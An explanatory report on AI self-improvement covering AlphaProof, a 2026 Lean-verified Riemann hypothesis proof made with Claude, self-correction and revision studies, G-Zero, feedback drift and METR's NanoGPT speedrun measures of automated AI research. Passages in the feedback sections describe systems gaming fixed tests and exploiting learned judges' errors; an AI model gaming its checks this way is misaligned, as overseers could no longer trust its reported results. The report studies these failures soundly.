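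Schaul calls the system hypothetical but not implausible, and he doesn't estimate how long it would take beyond "at some point". Proving the Riemann hypothesis earns one point if it is in C, the same as the easiest exercise, and nothing otherwise, so the reward doesn't steer the agent towards the result the observer wants. The checker guarantees that every point is for a valid proof, but whether the agent ever proves the hypothesis depends on which statements are in C and which lemmas it thinks of writing.

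### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a real system along similar lines. A network with 3 billion weights reads the current goal in Lean and produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search program uses both to explore many sequences of tactics. The estimate lets the search compare unfinished proofs, which makes up for the kernel's uninformative verdicts.

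AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs. When a proof splits into independent goals, only the longest branch counts. If one goal needs five tactics and the other eight, the score is −8, not −13.

The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. After that it learned from its own attempts at proving statements. People had formalised far too few problems for this, so DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million statements in Lean. Mistranslation did little harm, because a garbled problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For each attempt, the software chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove the statement, and the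 network learned from success at either.

This stage used about as much computation as 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for 20 days. The share of statements that AlphaProof had neither proved nor disproved kept falling, and its results on unseen competition problems kept improving. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search steps.

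Unlike the self-play methods in the previous section, AlphaProof did not start to get worse. Reliable marking can't fully explain this, because Absolute Zero had it too. AlphaProof also had an enormous stock of problems that its own training could not narrow. Its search could find proofs that the network would not have written on its own, so the network could learn from more than the answers it already tended to produce. The published results don't show how much each of these contributed.

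When AlphaProof attempts the hardest problems, it generates many variants of the target problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and trains on them with the same reinforcement learning as before. On two benchmarks, extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one chip raised the share of problems solved by over 10 percentage points. Training on variants raised it by another 15 points, but used an average of up to hundreds of chip-days per problem.

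At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem, and the two systems' combined score was enough for a silver medal. However, AlphaProof needed days of computation, far longer than the hours contestants are given.

AlphaProof has close counterparts to Schaul's checker, conjectures and reward, and after the translation its main training needed no further human proofs. The match is weakest for the store of lemmas, because AlphaProof builds up skill in its weights rather than a body of results. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told the Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, that mathematicians cite known theorems, while AlphaProof has to prove from scratch anything that Lean's library lacks.

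### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the dates from Alpöge's note. The work started in earnest on 6 October, the day OpenAI announced that a model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. After trying several other approaches, Alpöge and Claude made the decisive advance on 15 November by combining existing methods. By the next day they had extended the result to the Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family that includes the zeta function.

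Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was already combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". It made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, and he admits he doesn't yet understand all the mathematics in the result.

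Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since set out the main argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number from zero to a million that is divisible by a million must be either zero or a million.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people had by then recompiled the files without finding an error. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. People had written that definition beforehand, in a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions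 in Lean* (2025) describes, so neither Claude nor Alpöge chose the wording. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption.

Several independent checkers also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid argument. The testers ran the checkers on an inert export, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The proof had taken six weeks to find, and con-leche checked it in just over three minutes in Sutherland's test.

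Mathematicians knew the proof was correct well before they understood it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, told the Hindustan Times, "we just don't know what the proof is".

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, a more readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers had already tried deleting every result that the final theorem didn't use. This would have removed at most 8% of the code, and their trimmed version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it, and repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, while people gave direction and advice. The kernel made such drastic editing safe because anyone could rerun the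 checkers on the result.

### How close was this to the thought experiment?

The result is the one Schaul described, a verified proof of the theorem his observer was waiting for, but a different process led to it.

| | Schaul's system | AlphaProof | The 2026 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Lean or similar | Lean | Lean |
| Problems | A stock of conjectures | About 80 million translated statements | One target, which people chose |
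| Lemmas | A growing store | Only Lean's existing library | A large body of new results, built for this proof |
| Learning from its own proofs | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Help from outside | None | None in the main training, once the statements exist | A mathematician's direction |

The lemmas are the closest match. The volunteers who mapped the original files found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. Nearly all the rest built tools for that argument, including mature theories that Lean's library lacked. Some of the method may also be reusable, as Schaul's lemmas were meant to be. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to another family of zeta functions, although it assumes three published results without proving them in Lean.

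Alpöge's direction is the clearest difference. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the collaboration to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. It is hard to say how much Alpöge's direction mattered. According to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in an earlier attempt but produced a smaller result about the zeta function as a by-product. The model and the available mathematics may have changed between the two attempts, so comparing them doesn't isolate Alpöge's contribution.

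Learning matters more for the question of self-improvement. In Schaul's system, each proof makes the agent better at finding the next one. No public account reports that Claude's weights changed during those six weeks, or that Anthropic trained it on its own proofs in a closed loop. Within the project, Claude could build on earlier results by reading them, without further training. Anthropic may well have used proof checking when it trained the model, but it hasn't published enough to confirm this. Lean's role in the search is also unclear. Alpöge writes that he and Claude "have also formalized the arguments", which suggests that they worked out at least some of the proof in ordinary mathematics and translated it afterwards.

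The proof is therefore strong evidence that a language model can reach results far beyond its training data when a checker is available, but weak evidence that a closed loop can produce such a model. AlphaProof is better evidence that a closed loop can work, although the problems it solved were much easier.

### A third of the best-known problems

The proof of one famous theorem could come from a lucky match between a problem and a method, so it helps to look at many problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted how many of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematical papers had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. The count was 32, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

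Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the possible explanation that AI is good at searching for counterexamples, where one lucky find can settle a question. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is, and AI companies have deliberately chosen famous ones. Even so, a fixed list is much harder to distort than a selection of successes. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

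Many of the results needed far less direction than Alpöge gave. The results OpenAI released on 6 October came from one internal model, which attempted about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a standard prompt. OpenAI reported progress on 372 of them, or 9%, and described 63% of those as fully solved, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The average result took about as much computation as a ChatGPT Pro subscriber would use in three hours. People still chose the problems, and OpenAI has not said which ones the model failed on, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out.

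The same release shows the value of machine checking. Leech and colleagues put the share of problems with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while the Hindustan Times counts 127 problems, or 34%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three lacked Lean proofs.

Progress this fast could also use up the supply of good problems. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians used to come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and that settling conjectures on an industrial scale may break this cycle. A closed loop would face the same difficulty once it had proved everything within reach in C. It would then have to invent worthwhile conjectures itself, and the kernel can't be used to identify them.

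### Does the ability carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, thinks the methods behind the proof should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making AI better at making AI. Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics from practice on code and GPT-6 Astra's results in theoretical physics are decent evidence for this kind of transfer. But the argument applies only to work that has a definite test.

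Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, told the BBC that mathematics is the canary in the coal mine for science and society, and that people should no longer underestimate the raw intellectual ability of these systems, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. Amnon Shashua, in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, expects enormous practical consequences because all science is based on mathematics. He has a commercial interest, since his start-up doubleAI works on problems of this kind and has raised over $220 million.

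The newsletter Understanding AI takes seriously the opposite possibility, that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector adds that physics needs experiments to decide between equally consistent theories. Better deduction can show what each theory predicts but not which prediction is true, so a closed loop would not be enough to choose between them.

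Mathematics also includes work that a proof kernel cannot check, such as explaining a proof. Researchers have complained about how poorly AI explains its arguments, and only one of the 175,187 files in the original Riemann proof contained any comments. On this theorem, the model was thus far ahead of people at proving but behind them at explaining. The lack of explanation may partly reflect what Alpöge asked for, since Claude wrote extensive documentation for the 300,000-line version within days. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein's fuller account, which he wrote with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, had reached 265 pages in its second version and still had gaps.

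Another example is "theory building", mathematicians' term for inventing concepts that show why a result is true, as negative numbers make sense of taking three from two. Many had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require a new theory. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to say how much of Claude's proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much comes from existing techniques. His colleague Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier, weaker result but thinks Claude's proof has "completely different ingredients". If mathematicians find important new concepts in it, that would be evidence against the "abstraction barrier" that Genewein and colleagues describe, and the best evidence so far that training on checkable work also improves abilities that nobody can check directly.

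The evidence for transfer is weaker outside mathematics. The leading models fell short in Hong's test of real work, and in the week after the proof Mowshowitz's newsletter still described AI as remarkably bad at writing. These models are clearly better at such work than their predecessors, so some ability probably carries over, but much less than the results in mathematics would suggest. The Riemann hypothesis had a short, exact statement that everyone accepted before the search for a proof began. Much other work has no such statement, so the system needs some other way to measure its improvement.

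## Can a model judge its own work when nothing can check it?

No program can reliably grade an essay, a piece of advice or a translation, so a closed loop that covers most of language needs a less dependable source of feedback. The easiest one to use is the model itself. So far, models judge their own work best when they can check it against explicit conditions. Without such conditions, they tend to favour text that resembles their own.

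### A ranking of feedback signals

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals a self-improving system can learn from by how trustworthy they are.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Lean's kernel | Few tasks have one |
| Running the output | A program's tests | Faulty work can pass, and systems learn to game a fixed test |
| Learned judge | A reward model, or a model asked for a score | Limited by the judge's competence, and training exploits its errors |
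| The model's view of itself | Its confidence, or agreement among its answers | The easiest signal to game |

From top to bottom, the signals become less trustworthy but cover more tasks, because a model can give an opinion on anything. The survey's main finding is that systems have improved themselves most when their signal is near the top. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

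The pattern partly reflects the tasks. Tasks that a proof checker can mark also have definite answers, which might make them suit self-improvement regardless of the checker. A fairer test keeps the task the same and changes the signal. Qi's team did this with knights-and-knaves puzzles, and the models learned more from true answers than from their own verdicts. A good signal isn't enough on its own, since Lin's model collapsed even though real program tests scored its work.

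Learned judges, though ranked third, agreed with people about 80% of the time in a 2023 study cited by the survey. They also favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. A training loop can exploit each of these biases.

### Second thoughts

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Many researchers that year had hoped that a model could fix its mistakes if asked to look again. Some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop or revise. According to the survey, almost every new system bases its critique on something external, such as a search result or the output of a program.

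The result no longer holds in every case. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models a second attempt with no tools or hints. One test was SAT, in which the model has to find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false". Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the list. On average, the second attempt removed about two thirds of the errors.

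The other tests included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table covers DeepSeek V3.1, one of the five models. Its last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% |
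| BBEH, open answers | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% | 76% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8% | 58% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% | 22% |

If a share p of the answers is right, and revision corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones, the share that is right afterwards is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if p is below c/(c + s), the break-even accuracy in the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model changed most of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained accuracy, because few of its answers were right to begin with. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 40%, its accuracy would have fallen to 25%, so the model was closer to guessing again than to correcting mistakes.

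The formula also shows why the gains from repeated revision don't compound. If the rates stayed the same, accuracy would level off at the break-even figure. In practice the rates would probably get worse, because the easiest corrections come first.

Across the BBEH tasks, revision helped more where two language models had rated the answers as easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. It made little difference or lowered scores on tasks such as recommending films, which were neither checkable nor demanding. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained only one to three points on SAT and the reasoning tests. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

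Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which revision seemed likely to help, and they didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as a vote over several fresh attempts. So the gains show that a second pass can help, but not that self-criticism is the best use of the extra computation.

More rounds of self-critique may add little. The survey describes a 2025 experiment, the Mirror Loop, which put models from three companies through ten rounds of it. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round made it rise again. Revisions could also shrink because the answer was already good, so the experiment is better evidence that the loop settles on an answer than that the answer is wrong.

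### Revision can polish without correcting

Literary translation is a useful test because a translation can read beautifully and still be wrong. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models translate stories and then revise their own translations up to four times. The models translated from English into Czech, German, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and from Japanese into Chinese. The most dependable method was to translate a whole document and then revise it sentence by sentence, with a plain request for a better version.

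Professional translators rated the work of four of the models. The table shows how much each rating changed after revision.

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Revising improved the prose of all four models, but it improved accuracy only for the model with the weakest first drafts. Asking the models to list their errors before revising didn't help, partly because their lists had little in common with a separate judge's.

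When translators compared DeepSeek's drafts and revisions side by side, they preferred the revision's fluency in 76.5% of passages and the draft's in 2.0%. The results for accuracy varied by language. Excluding ties, they judged the revision more accurate in 37 of 40 comparisons in Spanish but only 14 of 27 in German.

A human editor looks for doubtful passages and repairs them. To see whether models do this, Tan and colleagues compared the words DeepSeek changed with the words it kept. In random pairs of one changed word and one kept word, the changed word was the less confident choice in the draft about 50.3% of the time, which is almost exactly chance.

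They also measured the probability DeepSeek assigned to each version. Revision made the text more probable as a piece of writing but less probable as a translation of its source. Tan and colleagues conclude that revision pulls a text towards the reviser's preferred way of writing. This helps if the reviser is better than the author, which cannot be the case when a model revises its own work. When DeepSeek revised a much weaker model's translations, an automatic quality score rose from 64.8 to 83.1 in one round. When the weaker model revised DeepSeek's, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9.

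A self-training loop that treated each revision as the better version would teach the model to write more smoothly, but might also teach it to translate less faithfully. A judge given only the finished text would still rate the revisions as better.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

When a model answers a plain question of fact, it has no source text to consult and can rely only on what training left in its weights. Song's team found that models gained almost nothing by selecting among their own answers to trivia questions. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show in *The Future of Facts* that a model can often recognise a fact it can't recall.

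Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten wordings of each. They then tested recall ("What cures this disease?") and recognition ("Does this drug cure it?"). Recognition consistently developed first. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

Commercial models show a similar gap on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge scores instead, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, which the researchers had made up. By the earlier filtering formula, screening its answers this way would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%, if it rejected its own wrong scores as often as the made-up ones.

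That condition is doubtful, because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible. This problem may explain why Song's result looks so much worse. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether models could use the gap to improve themselves, so their result is more encouraging for a person who wants to check a claim than for self-improvement without outside checks.

Models can also misjudge answers when the facts change. When the researchers trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to give the new answer but went on accepting the old one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed slight signs of this on questions about the weekly American music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the chart position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A model with this problem can accept an outdated answer long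 after it has stopped giving that answer itself.

### G-Zero: learning from a hint

*G-Zero*, from May 2026, tries to do without a judge. One model, the Proposer, writes a request and a short hint. The request might be for a resignation email that keeps the door open, and the hint to thank the manager for specific experiences and keep the reason for leaving brief. A second model, the Generator, answers the request without seeing the hint.

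The software then measures how much the hint would have changed that answer. It goes through the answer token by token and looks up the probability the Generator gives each token, first without the hint and then with it. The signal, called Hint-δ, is the average difference in the logarithms:

δ = (1/T) Σ [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request and hint)]

T is the number of tokens, and both probabilities also depend on the earlier part of the answer. δ is zero if the hint makes no difference and 0.69 if it makes every token half as likely. In the first round's training data, the average values of δ for different kinds of request were around 0.05, which means the hint makes a token about 5% less likely and a 100-token passage about 150 times less likely.

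The Proposer trains first, with δ as its reward. A high score is meant to require both a hard request and a useful hint, since a hint can change little when the request is easy and an empty hint changes nothing. The Proposer loses points for hints longer than 200 characters and for requests that resemble others in the batch.

Next, the Generator answers new requests both with and without their hints. Training then makes the hinted answer more likely and the unhinted one less likely when the Generator sees only the request. If this works, the Generator learns to write as if it had already received a good hint. Both models then go through a second round.

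The table compares the result with R-Zero, which learns from majority votes on maths questions. Each instructions figure averages four related scores, and each maths figure averages the scores on two competition sets.

| Model | Method | Chat | Following instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Before training | 8.9 | 52.8 | 8.8 |
| | R-Zero | 8.0 | 48.0 | 14.1 |
| | G-Zero, two rounds | 8.5 | 54.0 | 11.8 |
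| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | 24.1 | 67.2 | 3.2 |
| | R-Zero | 21.7 | 64.8 | 2.7 |
| | G-Zero, two rounds | 27.9 | 68.0 | 3.7 |

G-Zero avoided most of the damage that R-Zero did outside mathematics, and it raised the average of all seven scores by 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. But Qwen got slightly worse at chat, the only one of these tests that measures open-ended writing. Its largest gain was in maths, although maths made up only about a tenth of its training data. And although G-Zero trains without a judge, the evidence on writing still depends on another language model, which compares each chat answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

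The main weakness is that δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the change is an improvement. Suppose the request is for the capital of Australia and the hint gives Sydney. The hint makes "Canberra" much less likely, so the Proposer scores well, and training on the pair would teach the Generator to prefer "Sydney". A hint to answer in rhyming couplets would also score well, even if nobody wanted verse.

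G-Zero partly guards against this by training the Generator only on the half of the pairs with the smaller shifts. Large shifts can destabilise training, and they often come from hints that give the answer away. But a small shift can still introduce a small mistake. The paper's mathematical guarantee also requires the hinted answer to be better nearly always, which is what needs checking. In the survey, Chen and colleagues describe a related method that trains a model to imitate a copy of itself with extra information. Much of what the model learned was style, because the copy wrote shorter and more direct text. G-Zero's contrast between hinted and unhinted answers could also teach style, and two rounds are too few to tell.

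### Many small games

Schaul accepts that one reliable judge for all of language may not be possible, and proposes splitting the problem among many language games, such as debate and negotiation, each with its own rules and score. The idea of language games comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that words get their meaning from the many activities in which people use them.

A dependable score is much easier to write for one narrow game than for language as a whole. In a negotiation game, for example, the software can give each side a secret list of what that side values, then add up what it obtains. An agent that plays thousands of such narrow games would practise a wide range of skills, so the games would help with coverage as well as feedback.

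A "meta-critic" decides which games are worth playing, so no single game has to match what people want. It can make that decision after seeing how a game has affected the agent. With 1,000 games and 10,000 rounds of each, a judge of answers has to mark 10 million results, while a judge of games makes only 1,000 decisions and can spend 10,000 times as much effort on each. Schaul also thinks it may be much easier to notice bad behaviour afterwards than to design a game that prevents it.

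The objection is that there is no dependable score for the choice of games. Suppose the negotiation game teaches the agent to bluff, and the agent's score rises. The meta-critic has to decide whether the agent is now a better negotiator or a worse adviser, and the rules of the game don't determine which. If the meta-critic relies on a fixed set of sample tasks, the system can become good at those tasks and little else. If it rewards games in which the agent is improving quickly, it may favour pointless ones, since an agent can make steady progress at memorising an arbitrary code.

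Schaul raises this problem himself when he considers an agent that invents and selects its own games. He says that this task lacks the clear feedback the games themselves provide, and he leaves open whether measures such as learning progress would be enough. His proposal requires the hard judgement less often, which is an advantage, but each mistake then misdirects thousands of rounds.

Choosing a research question is a practical version of the same task. In SoundnessBench, a benchmark described in the survey, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions that human reviewers had scored. The models were consistently too optimistic, and the benchmark's designers concluded that models couldn't yet be trusted to screen proposals alone. The models were given these proposals, but a system that directed its own research would also have to think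 of the questions and notice when one was no longer worth asking. Chen and colleagues know of no benchmark that tests this.

### How feedback drifts

A judge that works well at first can become unreliable without changing. Suppose a company trains a reward model on people's ratings of answers between 100 and 300 words long, and within that range people prefer the longer ones. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The language model then learns to write 400 words, then 800, then 2,000, and its score keeps rising even though the answers are now much longer than readers want. The ratings were accurate, but they covered only the kind of answer the old model gave.

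Training makes this worse because it favors answers that the judge overrates. If a score is the sum of an answer's real quality and an error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of the top answer's apparent lead over the others is error. Quality still rises in this simple case. In real systems, though, the errors can grow as the outputs become stranger, and the survey cites work from 2022 showing that true quality peaks and then falls if training optimizes a learned score hard enough.

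When one model both writes and judges, its mistakes in the two roles are also correlated. Another study in the survey found that rewards tied to a model's confidence give too much credit to confident errors, so training reinforces them. The majority votes in R-Zero are vulnerable to the same problem.

What people want can change too. A closed system contains a record of what they wanted when it closed, and nothing inside it shows when that record is out of date. Chen and colleagues call a related failure "frame lock-in", in which a system keeps improving at a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. They consider it harder to detect than falling variety or overconfidence, because those affect quantities the system already tracks.

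Several groups have responded by letting the judge improve along with the model. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system, changes its evaluators as its agents change. This could keep the judge from falling behind, but if both learn from the same mistakes, they can gradually go wrong in the same way. The survey treats the outcome as an open question.

The more dependable remedy is to bring in outside information. People can periodically rate a fresh sample of outputs or check a few claims against outside sources. Schaul himself says that anyone who builds such a system should keep checking it and adjust it during training. The Mirror Loop result suggests that even one check can help, but nobody has yet worked out how little outside information a loop needs to keep improving.

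## Can language models do the research that improves language models?

AI researchers spend much of their time reading and writing. They read papers, propose changes to a model's design or training, write code, study the results and explain them to colleagues. A language model can attempt each of these tasks, so automated AI research looks at first like another form of self-improvement within language.

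But text cannot replace an experiment. Suppose a model predicts that a network will learn faster if its training steps shrink sooner. To test this, somebody has to train the network both ways, which takes chips, electricity and time. The comparison gives the model a fact that its own text did not contain. The loop therefore takes in information from outside, unlike Schaul's closed circle of philosophers.

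An experiment that keeps the same training text and chips is a borderline case, because it only shows what follows from them, much as the Python software in Absolute Zero shows what a program does. But work on a leading model usually also brings in new data, new hardware and users' reactions.

The loop benefits from being open to outside evidence, since an experiment can correct a model's mistaken beliefs about training. However, each round takes as long as its experiments do. A model could also succeed at this research without being good at learning from its own text.

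### AlphaEvolve

AI research is easiest to automate when a program can score each attempt, and Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for such cases. A person gives it a description of the problem, a simple program that already works, and an evaluator (software that scores any new version). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from a database into prompts, and language models suggest changes. The evaluator then runs and scores each changed program. The best programs that still give correct results go back into the database, so AlphaEvolve can use them in later prompts.

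If the database kept only the top scorers, it might soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by evolving several groups separately, or by keeping the best program of each length or complexity even when others score higher. A slower program may contain an idea that becomes useful after some other change.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel is a small routine that a chip runs over and over. These figures imply that this one took up only about 5% of the training time, so eliminating it could have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise kernels from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Its scheduling method for data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, according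 to Google Cloud.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this 1% gain is a real but small case of AI speeding up the training of its successors. Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 such gains in succession, and later ones would be harder to find because the easiest kernels to improve come first.

People also still decide what counts as an improvement, which can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months working out which constraints and objectives would lead it to valid solutions.

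### The NanoGPT speedrun

Google's figures show what AlphaEvolve achieved, but not what the same gains would have cost with human researchers. METR made that comparison in July 2026 using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a fixed prediction error on a fixed collection of web text. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their ideas have proved useful outside the contest, including Muon, a now widely used method for adjusting a model's weights during training.

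METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so the horizon marks where people become the better investment. If A(x) is the percentage speedup an agent achieves after spending x dollars, and people need $2,500 for each 1%, the horizon is the value of x at which

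A(x) = x / 2,500

The $2,500 comes largely from interviews with two prolific contestants. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six contributions that together saved 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR combined this with estimates from a language model that read the submitted code, and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded up.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the record of March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each run could spend up to $10,000 over five days on the model and on chips for its experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR repeated the measurements afterwards to check whether the improvements were real. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, which gave them horizons of $0. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster, a horizon of $2,300, and Claude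 Opus 4.8 had made it about 1.5% faster, a horizon of $3,300. At METR's rate, people would have made training about 4% faster with the full $10,000.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

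The speedups themselves are more solid, but they were modest and less useful than they look. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", and judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes good enough to adopt. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of feeding text to the chips, which it found by timing each step of training. He rejected other changes as brittle, such as freezing part of the network once its error came within 0.001 of the target, which helps a model reach this contest's target but does little for anyone training a different model.

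Running an agent ten times doesn't produce ten times the gain, even if the agent reliably beats people for $1,000. METR explains this with a comparison to picking apples. If agents can reach only the low branches, the first run picks those apples and leaves none for the second. People can reach higher, so their progress on the speedrun has stayed fairly steady as the easy ideas ran out.

The study may understate what agents can do. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR considers its own software inefficient. Cheaper experiments would help only to a limited extent, however, because the agents were improving very slowly by the end. One human contestant said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The starting record also included some improvements that earlier agents had found. And METR tested agents working alone, while a person working with an agent might do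 better than either alone.

Newer models have since done better on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change little beyond the method for adjusting weights. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect let GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on it for two weeks. According to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The two agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of H200 chip time, which would cost about $42,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

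Prime Intellect then carried out 153 runs with 18 models for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best results, with Claude Fable 5 at 2,726 steps, Claude Opus 5 at 2,920, Claude Opus 4.8 at 3,018 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 3,042. Fable 5's run lasted nearly nine days and Opus 4.8's only three, which accounts for part of the difference, but Fable 5 was already ahead after 24 hours. The expenditure horizons from July are therefore probably out of date. An agent whose returns never fell below people's would have no horizon. METR notes that if this held across all of AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

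### Editing the weights directly

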